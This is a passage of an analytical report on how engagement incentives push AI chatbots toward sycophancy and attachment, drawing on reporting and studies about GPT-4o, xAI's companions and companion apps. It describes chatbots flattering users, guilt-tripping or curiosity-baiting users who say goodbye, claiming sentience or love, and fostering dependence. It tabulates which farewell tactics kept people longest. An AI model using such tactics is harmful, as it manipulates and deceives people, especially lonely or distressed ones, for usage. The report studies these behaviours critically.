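At a public Q&A in late October 2025, questions about GPT-4o outnumbered all others. Altman acknowledged that the model was harming some users but promised that paying adults could keep it, at least for now.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. The previous August, Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any removal, and users got 15 days. OpenAI said it was removing the model because newer models had the warmth people had asked for and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. Developers could still use it through the API (OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*).

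The announcement didn't mention harm. But in internal meetings, officials said they were retiring the model partly because they found its potential for harm hard to contain, according to people the Journal interviewed for the article in To Vima. Lawyers for people suing the company credited the lawsuits with the model's retirement.

The 0.1% figure understates GPT-4o's popularity because only people paying at least $20 a month could use it, and they had to select it from a submenu for every new chat. Even so, 0.1% could amount to hundreds of thousands of people, and more than 20,000 signed petitions against the retirement. Fortune (2026) quotes one user who wrote that other models could say "I love you" but only GPT-4o "made me feel it".

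OpenAI therefore gave up its most criticised model only once few customers still used it. In August, when withdrawing the model would have meant losing more users, the company reversed its decision in a day. This doesn't prove that OpenAI based its decisions on usage, because it also needed time to build a replacement that people would accept. But the final withdrawal is weak evidence that the company will protect users when doing so means losing many of them.

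### "Code Orange" and "healthy engagement"

In October 2025, Turley declared another "Code Orange", this time over growth. He wrote to all employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set several goals, including a 5% increase in daily active users by the end of the year. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute this account to four employees who could read the messages on Slack.

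A company can attract 5% more daily users without flattering them, by making its chatbot faster or more reliable. Schechner and colleagues report that Fidji Simo, who then led OpenAI's products, wanted those improvements. Slower growth may have had little to do with GPT-5's manner, since Google had just released a popular image generator and its Gemini app had briefly overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's app store. But the memo does show that the head of ChatGPT saw the safer model's lack of connection with users as a commercial problem.

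OpenAI says it aims for "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson Hannah Wong told the Times that the company wants to help users thrive, and that it pays attention to whether they return because this shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". People often do return to a product because it is useful, but HH also brought users back more often, and OpenAI withdrew it within days because it flattered them.

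OpenAI had some evidence that more use isn't always better. With researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, it surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used the chatbot daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that heavy use harmed them, since lonely or distressed people may use chatbots more, but it is a reason not to treat heavy use as a sign that users are doing well.

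In early December 2025, after Google released a stronger model, Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", partly to reach the top of LM Arena. Training data of this kind had contributed to the April update. Altman also wanted ChatGPT to make more use of the information it had about each user, although OpenAI had found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse. According to Schechner and colleagues, Altman believed that the company had dealt with the worst effects of training on user feedback and could now benefit from it. An OpenAI spokeswoman told them that the company balances this feedback with expert review and extensive testing so that it can make ChatGPT warmer without making it overly agreeable.

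The alerts may sound more dramatic than they are. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told Bloomberg that the company had declared several code reds to focus staff on one topic (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says*, 2025). OpenAI had also declared one over sycophancy in the spring. The October alert came with a number that managers could check every day, unlike the spring alert as reported.

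### Who can say no to a popular model?

Reporting from 2026 partly shows how this balance has shifted. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had worked on safety policies and pricing at OpenAI for two years, resigned in February over its introduction of adverts. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Hitzig doesn't object to adverts in themselves but has "deep reservations" about the company's strategy. Covering the resignation, The Decoder writes that OpenAI already optimises for engagement and has made its chatbot more flattering despite internal warnings. Tests of successive models would be better evidence of whether flattery has increased.

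In 2026, OpenAI also merged its safety team into its research division, and Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left. According to The Next Web, Chen argues that safety staff will influence a model from the start of its development instead of checking it just before launch. Critics reply that a team that reports to the research division is less independent of it. OpenAI similarly places work on personality inside a team that trains its models, according to its job advert *Agent Post-Training, Personality*.

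The April update partly supports both sides. Model Behavior examined HH after engineers had built it and users had approved it, so stopping it meant abandoning a finished product. Earlier involvement might have kept the thumbs signal from gaining so much influence. But the team's review was also the only safeguard that detected the flattery before launch, perhaps because its members judged the model by something other than its scores. Staff who share responsibility for those scores may find it harder to object to a model that scores well.

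At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, usage seems to have had even more influence. In *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation from early 2026, Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin report that Musk championed a measure called "user active seconds", the time people spend talking to the chatbot Grok. For most of 2025, the company's AI safety team had only two or three members. The Post also obtained the instructions for Grok's companion characters. One character was to be extremely jealous and expect the user's undivided adoration, and another was to leave people "wanting more right now". Musk and xAI didn't respond to the Post's detailed questions.

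OpenAI says ChatGPT's flattery was an unintended result of training, and a sycophancy test could have caught it. Such a test would do nothing about the possessiveness of xAI's chatbot, because someone at xAI wrote it into the instructions and the company was getting the behaviour it had asked for.

Anthropic differs in the other direction, at least in that it tested for sycophancy three years before the April update. The three companies operate in much the same market, so competition alone doesn't determine how a company behaves. Management, sources of revenue and what a company chooses to measure also matter.

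The April update shows that a company can release a sycophantic model despite a written rule against sycophancy and staff who recognise the problem, but one case can't show how often this happens. This one became public because the update failed so visibly. Outsiders will probably never hear of a flattering model that wins its A/B test if the company rejects it, or of a slightly flattering one that wins, is released and causes no outcry. Companies could fill this gap by publishing, for each release, how the rejected candidates compared with the chosen one on sycophancy and daily user returns.

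## Studies of chatbots that try to keep people talking

A chatbot can bring people back without flattering them, by making them feel bad about leaving, messaging them first, claiming to care about them, or ending every reply with another question.

### Emotional appeals when a user says goodbye

Some people say goodbye to a chatbot before they close the app. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas and colleagues found farewells in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a wellness companion, and in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot. The share rose above half in very long conversations. A goodbye therefore signals to the chatbot that a user, often a keen one, is about to leave.

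The team tested how six companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the app's chatbot, and then said something like "I think I'll log off now". The team did this 200 times per app and judged by hand whether each reply was manipulative. PolyBuzz's replies were manipulative 59% of the time, Talkie's 57%, Replika's 31%, Character.AI's 26.5% and Chai's 13.5%. None of Flourish's were, and the average for the other five apps was 37.4%. Flourish may differ because it is a public benefit corporation that sold no premium extras at the time.

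Real users might get different replies than GPT-4o did. On some of the apps, users create the characters, so part of the clinginess may come from those users and not from the company.

The team tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 people chat with a chatbot for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye. The chatbot replied with either a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative messages taken from the apps. People could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how much they would want to stop using the app.

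| Reply to the goodbye | Share of the apps' manipulative replies | Average time people stayed | Messages they sent | Wish to quit (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| "Grabs" the user's arm and forbids them to go | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
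| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people talking longer than an ordinary farewell did. The largest increase reported in the paper's abstract is 14-fold, but its results section shows that the hint increased messages about 16-fold and time only about sixfold.

People stayed after the hint because they were curious. Anger explained some of the extra messages after the other tactics, as people told the chatbot off. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the effects. The team also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing, and in 75% of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many replied out of politeness, including one who reassured a pleading chatbot, "You have been more than enough."

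In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. People who got the hint stayed longer than those who got an ordinary farewell, even though they did not expect to enjoy continuing any more, which points to manipulation.

The direct gain for a company is small, though. If 12% of conversations include a goodbye and the hint adds 82 seconds to each of those, the average conversation gets about 10 seconds longer. Among very long conversations, half include a goodbye, so the average gain is about 40 seconds. The experiments didn't measure whether people came back the next day, which probably matters more to a company.

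Competition might eliminate the cruder tactics. Pleading added 26 seconds but raised the wish to quit by 24 points, so a company that measured both would probably drop it. The same company would have good reason to keep the hint, which held people longest and didn't make them want to quit, even though readers rated it as more manipulative than an ordinary farewell.

The apps' makers don't appear to have made this calculation, since the most common tactic, complaining that the user is leaving too soon, was one of the least effective. Some of these replies may therefore be by-products of role-play, with chatbot characters imitating needy people in fiction. A company has less of an excuse when it builds the appeal into the app itself. In 2025, Character.AI warned people deleting their accounts that they would lose their chats, their memories and "the love that we shared", in a message quoted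 in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026).

### Messages the user didn't ask for

An unprompted message can bring back a user who has already left, which an appeal at the end of a conversation cannot do.

In July 2025, Business Insider reported on leaked documents about a Meta project called Omni. SiliconANGLE's *Meta is developing chatbots that will send unsolicited messages to users* (2025) reports that Meta was working with Alignerr, a data-labeling company, on chatbots that would message people first on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. According to guidelines quoted in Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages*, the project would provide value for users and "help to improve re-engagement and user retention". BusinessGhana's *Meta has found another way to keep you engaged* reproduces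 a sample message in which a character called "The Maestro of Movie Magic" hopes the user is having "a harmonious day" and asks whether they have discovered any new soundtracks.

The Decoder reports that a chatbot could write only to people who had sent it at least five messages within 14 days, and could send only one follow-up. These limits protect people who have barely used a chatbot, but they also direct the messages at people who have already shown interest and are probably the easiest to win back.

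The farewell study measured an effect on usage but couldn't establish what the companies intended. The Meta guidelines do state an intention to increase usage, though they aren't evidence that the messages succeeded.

Whether a message that a chatbot sends first is manipulative depends on what triggered it. Someone who asked for a reminder to take their medicine will be glad to get one. Personal agents such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, which the companies launched in autumn 2026, may also have good reasons to write first, for instance when a flight is cancelled. That news is useful even if the user never replies. But a message sent because the user has been quiet for three days mainly serves the company. Companies could make this easy to check by publishing what triggers their agents' messages, and they could let users turn off each kind.

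### Claims of feelings or friendship

If a chatbot seems to have feelings, closing the app can feel like abandoning someone. Users of the chatbot Jessie were polite to it after 15 minutes together, and leaving may be much harder for people who have spent months with a chatbot they believe loves them.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* covers 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. About four-fifths of the conversations were with GPT-4o. The chatbots claimed or implied they were sentient in 21% of their messages. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience.

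Conversations lasted longer after claims of sentience, as they did after romantic messages, though this could again be because the users were already attached. The researchers sought out people who had been harmed, so their figures don't measure how often ordinary users see this behaviour.

General assistants also try to befriend people. Kran and colleagues' DarkBench measures "user retention", which mostly means this kind of behavior. The rate of such behavior ranged from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Meta's Llama 3 70B. Anthropic's four models ranged from 41% to 84%, so a company's general attitude to safety doesn't determine how its models behave. The benchmark didn't test whether the friendliness made anyone stay longer.

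Newer models do better on a related test. Huang and colleagues gave 26 models 969 opening messages, some real and some adapted, and checked the replies for nine faults. These include flattery, engagement hooks, claiming emotions and inventing a personal life. The table shows how often selected models failed a check.

| Model | Failed checks |
|---|---|
| Grok-3 (early 2025) | 67% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | 29% |
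| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 19% |
| Grok-4.7 (September 2026) | 14% |

DeepSeek's and Alibaba's open models stayed at around 60%. These figures combine all nine faults, so a model's score for engagement hooks alone could be much better or worse. The team also chose messages that older models had handled badly, which makes the rates higher than in everyday use. But the improvement is probably real, since Grok-4.7 and GPT-6 Astra also scored best on longer conversations that the team had kept secret.

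Two of the most common faults concern relationships. Across all the models, the chatbot failed in 63% of the relevant checks to say it was an AI to someone who seemed to be treating it as a person. The rate was also 63% for presenting itself as a source of comfort or a substitute for human company to someone who was distressed or having trouble with a relationship. Giving a model more time to reason didn't help.

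Grok ranked first on the benchmark, which tests the underlying model without a character's instructions. But xAI had instructed one of Grok's companion characters to be extremely jealous. A company can therefore train a well-behaved model and then write a companion that behaves badly, which a test of the model alone would miss.

### Follow-up questions: hooks or help?

Huang and colleagues define an engagement hook as a tactic that prolongs the conversation, encourages return visits or fosters dependence beyond what the user asked for. For example, a chatbot asked how many cups 200 grams of flour makes might answer, then offer to reveal the one mistake that ruins most cakes. Replying "yes" takes a second, and the next answer can end with another offer. Like the hint in the farewell experiment, the offer works by arousing curiosity.

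But a follow-up question can be the most useful part of a reply. If someone writes that they can't face going to work, a good listener will probably ask what happened before giving advice.

Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Chatbots Accommodate*, examined how chatbots respond to people in vulnerable moments. They used conversations donated by Character.AI and Replika users, and conversations that 110 study participants had with GPT-4.1 over four weeks. A language model sorted each user message into one of five states, such as distress or asking for help, and each reply into one of seven types. The team then estimated how likely each type of reply was for each state.

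GPT-4.1 tended to give advice. When users expressed internal distress, it was 25 percentage points more likely to give advice than Character.AI and 30 points more likely than Replika. Replika mostly asked follow-up questions, while Character.AI had no dominant response, probably because the data mixed many characters.

When users expressed internal distress, the probability that GPT-4.1 would ask a follow-up question fell by about 8 percentage points a week, or roughly 25 points between the first week and the fourth. The model increasingly set boundaries or referred people elsewhere instead, but it rarely challenged what they said. The decline runs against the idea that chatbots ask questions mainly to keep people talking, since they might then be expected to ask more as users become attached.

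Chu and colleagues consider this decline a failure, because questions can help people think a problem through instead of dwelling on it. In exploratory comparisons, GPT-4.1 also asked fewer questions of people with more depression, anxiety and loneliness when something external had upset them. A company that promised fewer follow-up questions could therefore make its chatbot worse for the people who most need it to listen.

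The audit doesn't rule out that companion apps use questions to keep people talking. The team tracked only GPT-4.1 over time, and ran it with minimal instructions, outside any commercial app. Replika's many questions could be attentive or could be a way of prolonging the conversation, and counting them can't show which. A better test would be whether the user's answer changes what the chatbot does next. The offer about cakes fails this test because it only leads to another message, while a question about what happened at work could pass because the answer can lead to better advice.

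### Does heavy use harm people?

These tactics matter less if more conversation is harmless. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) carried out a survey and a month-long trial that provide both correlations and experimental results.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) combined a survey with automated checks for emotional content in more than 3 million conversations. Among about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most rarely or never had emotional conversations. Such conversations were common for roughly a tenth of these users, and for a few they made up more than half of the total. A small group became more emotional with the chatbot over time, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbot or events in those people's lives had caused the change.

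The month-long trial offers stronger evidence, but only on some questions. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person a type of chatbot and a type of topic, but not how long to talk, and there was no comparison group without a chatbot.

| Comparison | Randomly assigned? | Result |
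|---|---|---|
| Engaging voice, neutral voice or text | Yes | People averaged 6.16, 5.56 and 4.35 minutes a day |
| More or less daily use | No | Heavier users were lonelier, socialised less and depended more on the chatbot |
| Before and after the month | No | People became slightly less lonely but also socialised less |

Chatbot design affected how long people talked, although part of the gap between voice and text may exist because speaking and typing take different amounts of time. Comparing the two voices avoids this problem, and people spent about 11% longer with the engaging one. The results for heavy use are only correlations, and the changes over the month could have come from holidays or the season.

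Among people who talked to the chatbot for the same amount of time, those with the engaging voice were less lonely and less dependent than those using text. This comparison is hard to interpret because the engaging voice made people talk longer. Six minutes a day is average for the engaging voice but unusually long for text, so the text users in this comparison may have been more inclined to become dependent in the first place. Holding time constant also hides any harm that the engaging voice does by making people talk longer.

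*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examined whether participants would rather discuss personal problems with a human or an AI. After a month of daily personal conversations with ChatGPT, preference for a human had fallen by 10.3% and preference for an AI had risen by 11.6%. Preferences hardly changed among people assigned impersonal topics. Because topics were randomly assigned, the personal conversations probably caused the shift, even though the researchers hadn't told ChatGPT to act as an emotional supporter.

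This is still a stated preference, and people may not act on it. Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited finished the trial, and those who enjoyed confiding in a chatbot may have been more likely to stay. Shi and colleagues argue that companies' pursuit of engagement strengthens the effect, but the trial didn't test that.

A smaller experiment suggests that most people don't get hooked on companion chatbots. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to use either a companion chatbot or word games for 21 days, and 65 people from each group answered a survey four weeks later. After the study ended, 14 had kept using the chatbot and 40 had kept playing the games. At the time of the survey, 6 were still using the chatbot and 26 were still playing.

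But these participants hadn't chosen to use a companion, and people who do may be lonelier or more easily attached. In the OpenAI and MIT research, emotional use was concentrated in a small group. An A/B test that reports only averages could therefore miss serious harm to a few people, or even count their extra hours of use as a success.

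## What companies have promised and how well they keep their promises

The main chatbot companies have all made promises about flattery, dependence, honesty or advertising, but outsiders can check only some of them. OpenAI's promises are spread over several documents, including its May 2025 account of the failed ChatGPT update, *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) and *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026).

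None of the promises in the table below carries a self-imposed penalty, so the last column gives the most likely consequence of breaking each one.

| Company and date | Promise | Could an outsider check it? | If the company breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2025 | To block launches over behaviour problems "even when metrics like A/B testing look good" | No, the decision is internal | Nothing, unless users notice the problem |
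| OpenAI, August 2025 | "Gentle reminders during long sessions to encourage breaks" | Yes, by having a long chat | Users can see that the reminders have gone |
| OpenAI, January 2026 | "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT" | No, this depends on internal goals | Staff or court documents might reveal it |
| OpenAI, January 2026 | "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" | Partly, by comparing accounts with and without adverts | Users may leave, and regulators may call it deception |
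| OpenAI, March 2026 | Models avoid sycophancy by default | Yes, by testing replies | OpenAI changes the model or the rule |
| Anthropic, January 2026 | Claude should not flatter users or foster reliance that isn't in their interest | Yes, by testing replies | Critics can cite the constitution |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No adverts in Claude | Yes, at a glance | Anthropic has said it would explain any change |
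| Google, November 2025 | Gemini 3 gives insight instead of flattery | Partly, since Google set no standard for this | Reviewers may dispute the claim |
| Meta, October 2025 | Parents can block teenagers' private chats with AI characters | Yes, parents can try the setting | Parents can complain |
| xAI, August 2025 | To release only models that are dishonest in less than half of cases on a test called MASK | Yes, outsiders can run a public version | Critics can publish the score |
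| Character.AI, October 2025 | No open-ended chats for under-18s from late November | Partly, by posing as a teenager | Parents may sue |

Promises about features and adverts are the easiest to check, and promises about what a company optimises for are the hardest. The latter matter most when an honest model does worse than a less honest one in an A/B test. xAI's promise is unusually precise, but it would allow a model to be dishonest in 49% of cases on the honesty test it uses.

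These promises do little for adults who use companion apps. Character.AI's promise protects only minors, and in De Freitas and colleagues' test, more than a quarter of its chatbots' replies to farewells were manipulative. Meta did more for teenagers than it had promised by suspending their access to its AI characters in January 2026 while it built a new version. But in December 2025 it had begun using people's conversations with its AI to choose the adverts they see, which gives it a commercial reason to encourage more conversation.

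### Rules about sycophancy

OpenAI's Model Spec contains hard rules, which nobody outside the company can override, and defaults, which apply unless a user or developer asks for something else. The rule against sycophancy is a default. This reasonably allows a user to ask for a pep talk before an interview, but it may also allow the developer of a companion app to instruct OpenAI's models to be more flattering.

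OpenAI makes a firmer promise about its own products, that it will never use ChatGPT's system prompt to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity. Outsiders sometimes obtain these prompts, as a user called Pliny did in April 2025, so they have some chance of catching a breach.

OpenAI describes its Model Spec as a target, usually set up to three months ahead of how its models behave, and admits that its products don't yet fully match it. If training teaches a model something that contradicts the Spec, the company treats this as a serious bug and changes either the model or the Spec. Changing the Spec is sometimes right, because a rule can turn out to be bad, but it also lets OpenAI remove a mismatch by lowering its standard. Critics should therefore check how the Spec changes between published versions, as well as how the model replies.

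In March 2026, OpenAI released a set of test scenarios that covers as many of the Spec's rules as possible with a few examples each. Newer models complied more often than older ones, though OpenAI concedes that a small part of the improvement comes from judging old models by new rules. A few examples can't establish how a model treats users who are upset, attached to it or many messages into a conversation, but OpenAI also runs more detailed tests of sycophancy. *SpecEval* (2025), which tests models against their own developers' specifications, finds that significant gaps remain and cites the April 2025 update as an example.

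In a 2026 study quoted by Willison, Anthropic used an automatic classifier to check real conversations for several signs of honesty, including whether Claude pushed back and whether its praise matched the merit of the user's ideas. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing unflattering figures about its own product. The figure for relationship conversations is one of the most useful, because flattery there can harm people other than the user. But outsiders can't repeat the measurement without access to the conversations, so they have to trust Anthropic's classifier and its choice of what to publish.

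### Does OpenAI block launches over flattery?

In adjacent sentences, OpenAI made a weaker and a stronger promise about blocking launches. The weaker one was to "formally consider" problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, which would still allow OpenAI to launch after considering them. The stronger one was to block launches on the basis of indirect measurements or testers' impressions.ّThe stronger promise would probably have stopped HH, the April 2025 version.

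The same document contains promises that are easier to check. OpenAI said it would announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT's models and explain their known limitations. It also planned, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model and comment on it before launch.

Later documents show that OpenAI did develop tests. In August 2025, the company wrote that it had changed how it used feedback and was working on measures of long-term usefulness. The safety report it published with GPT-5 that month included scores for sycophancy. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it was adding emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models.

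A test can block a launch only if some result counts as a failure. In these documents, OpenAI doesn't say what sycophancy score would stop a release or name any model it held back for flattery. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the company blocks flattering models or measures the flattery and releases them anyway. OpenAI may still be keeping its promise, since a company has little reason to announce a product it decided not to launch. It could settle the question by publishing its pass mark before it tests the next model.

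The return of GPT-4o came close to being a public test of OpenAI's promise about model launches. On 4 August 2025, OpenAI admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Four days later, it agreed to bring the model back for paying subscribers. This didn't break the promise, at least on a literal reading, because GPT-4o was an old model. But that distinction made no difference to a user who had become dependent on GPT-4o. A better promise would cover every model a company offers.

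### Time spent and daily returns

OpenAI has described its attitude to time spent in three ways:

- In August 2025, it wrote that it cared more about whether users had done what they came for than about "time spent or clicks".
- In January 2026, it stated flatly that it did not optimise for time spent.
- In March 2026, it described a commitment in the Model Spec to optimise for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site".

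The March wording leaves OpenAI to decide which time is beneficial. Some judgement is unavoidable, because an hour spent learning Spanish is different from an hour spent reassuring a chatbot that it isn't being abandoned. But a company that profits from both has a reason to count more time as beneficial than it should.

When OpenAI began showing adverts in February 2026, its announcement, *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), included a passage on "long-term value" that left out the sentence about time from the company's January principles. The announcement also referred readers to those principles, so the omission is only weak evidence that OpenAI had changed its mind.

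A bigger problem is that all three statements are about time spent, while OpenAI also tracks how often people return. It could pursue its October 2025 goal of more daily users without breaking any of them. Suppose a lonely user who used to have one 40-minute conversation a week now opens ChatGPT for five minutes every morning. Their weekly use has fallen from 40 minutes to 35, but they now use it seven days a week instead of one. If they return more often because they have become attached to ChatGPT, a promise about time spent does nothing to prevent that.

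### Adverts near vulnerable users

Altman once called advertising a "last resort" for OpenAI, as Storyboard18 noted when the company announced plans to run ads in January 2026. He was expressing reluctance rather than making a promise, but the change shows how quickly a company's position can shift when its costs rise.

In its January principles, OpenAI promised to keep adverts away from sensitive subjects such as health, mental health and politics "during our test". Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* that it began accepting some health and finance adverts in August, and that it had changed its advertising rules four times since March. The January rule limits the conversations in which adverts can appear, while the August rule limits what they can sell, so OpenAI could allow an advert for vitamins and still keep it out of a conversation about cancer.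 OpenAI had also warned in its *Ad policies* that the permitted categories "may expand over time". It therefore loosened its rules without clearly breaking a promise, because the January promise covered only the test.

The *Ad policies* count grief, loneliness and relationship distress as forms of personal vulnerability. According to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI's safeguards help keep adverts out of emotionally vulnerable contexts. If they work, they also reduce the incentive to prolong such conversations, since an extra hour with a lonely user brings in no advertising revenue. But a user who has become attached to ChatGPT may return the next day to shop for shoes and see adverts then, so OpenAI can still gain indirectly from the attachment.

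OpenAI is giving advertisers outside checks that users lack. It is running trials in which two measurement companies, DoubleVerify and IAS, assess whether conversations are suitable for brands to appear in. The trials suggest that outside verification is practical when paying customers want it. Similar companies could assess whether adverts affect ChatGPT's answers, or how often adverts reach people in distress.

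New products can also make an old promise less useful. In September 2026, OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, described in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. A user who clicks an advert can start a conversation with an agent sponsored by the advertiser. The promise of independent answers applies to ChatGPT, but the sponsor presumably wants its agent to sell something, and some users may not distinguish that agent from ChatGPT.

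Communicate reports that Zoë Hitzig, the researcher who resigned over adverts, has warned in the New York Times about the commercial pressure on these principles. OpenAI's advertising leaders say they rank users' trust first, ahead of value to users, value to advertisers and revenue. Outsiders will be able to judge that ranking if they learn of a case where OpenAI had to choose between trust and revenue.

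### Why safety frameworks rarely cover flattery

Several companies publish safety frameworks, which list dangerous abilities to test for and the precautions each requires. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale.

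Ordinary flattery is unlikely to trigger this threshold. Google's test concerns what a model can do for someone who misuses it, while flattery, such as praising a bad business plan, is something a model tends to do in normal use. A model could be incapable of running a propaganda campaign and still tell every user what they want to hear.

Flattery can still do a lot of harm in total. If it led one in 10,000 of 500 million weekly users to make a serious mistake, such as stopping a medicine, it would affect 50,000 people a week. (The rate is hypothetical.) Each conversation would look minor, and a test for powerful manipulation would probably miss all of them.

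OpenAI moved in the opposite direction to Google. In April 2025, the month of the sycophantic update, it removed persuasion from the dangers tracked under its Preparedness Framework and said it would deal with the risk through the Model Spec and its usage rules. The same revision allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but OpenAI would have to announce the change and conclude that it didn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. By including this clause, OpenAI acknowledges the commercial argument's fourth premise, that one company's restraint is hard to sustain when its rivals show none, although the clause doesn't concern sycophancy.

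### How well did companies keep their promises to the White House?

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined the eight commitments that 16 companies made in 2023 and 2024. The companies promised to:

- test their models by trying to make them misbehave,
- share information about risks,
- protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model,
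- reward outsiders who report flaws,
- label AI-generated audio and images,
- report publicly on their models' abilities and limits,
- research risks to society,
- and help with major problems such as climate change.

The team divided these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest.

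The average score was 52% in the published abstract and 53.3% in the paper's main text. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, and Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for advanced AI, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where 11 scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure, not how products behave. Companies got no credit for keeping a promise if they published no evidence of it, and they got a point for good evidence even if they also did something that worked against the promise. Meta, for example, earned the child-protection point for working with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation. Companies also automatically received full marks for labelling audio or images if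 they don't make any. Anthropic gained four points this way. Without those indicators, it would have scored 20 out of 26, or 77% instead of 80%.

None of the 30 indicators mentions sycophancy, flattery, engagement or emotional dependence, so a company could have earned all 30 points and still released HH. The closest ones measure whether a company reports its models' limitations and risks to society, protects children, and empowers its trust and safety teams.

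Two of the five points that OpenAI missed are relevant to what went wrong four months later. One was for reporting its model's limitations, and the other was for empowering its trust and safety teams, which required evidence that they had adequate resources or authority. But missing these points hardly predicted the later problem, because 14 of the 16 companies missed the one for empowering safety teams.

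The pledges' vague wording makes it hard to say who kept them. A year after the first companies signed, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman told Transformer that OpenAI's rewards for reporting flaws excluded problems with its models, even though the pledge covered them (*AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*). But he thought that even a programme with many exclusions arguably complied. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for the same commitment at the end of 2024. OpenAI may have changed its programme in between, or the two assessments may have applied different standards.

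We also can't tell from the scores whether the pledges changed anything. Every company earned the point for describing what its model could do, but companies might have done that anyway because it is good marketing. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, perhaps six months after making a promise, what they have done differently because of it. They praise Anthropic for a web page that lists the steps it has taken on each of its commitments.

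### Can a chatbot report on its company's principles?

Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Do Chatbots Walk the Talk of Responsible AI?*, compared companies' stated principles with their chatbots' answers. They studied OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, in three steps:

1. They searched the companies' websites for definitions of responsible AI and for how the companies put them into practice. Google discussed the subject most fully, but no company explained how its principles shaped its chatbot or named who was accountable for them.
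2. They counted terms such as "fair", "safety" and "accountable" in technical reports from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. These made up 391 of about 97,900 words, or 0.4% (the paper misprints this as .004%). "Human rights" never appeared.
3. They asked each chatbot five questions about its training, such as how its developers had taught it to respect users' rights. The answers were broad and similar, with few specific examples.

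Aaronson and Moreno conclude that responsible AI isn't a top priority for these companies. Their evidence on what companies publish is reasonable. Their word counts are weaker evidence, because a technical report can describe a thorough honesty test without using any of the words they counted.

The chatbots' answers are weaker evidence still, because a model has no reliable access to the history of its own training and can give a plausible but false account of it. The researchers acknowledge that chatbots predict words, but argue that the answers still reflect what companies prioritised in training. However, a chatbot could describe its commitment to honesty and still agree with a user who wrongly says that water boils at 100 °C on Everest. The study didn't test for sycophancy, so it can't show whether any company kept a promise about it.

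### Self-regulation in other industries

The chemical industry has a longer record. In the late 1980s, after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the main American trade association created Responsible Care, a programme of environmental and safety standards that its members had to adopt. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members' and non-members' releases of toxic chemicals from 1987 to 1996.

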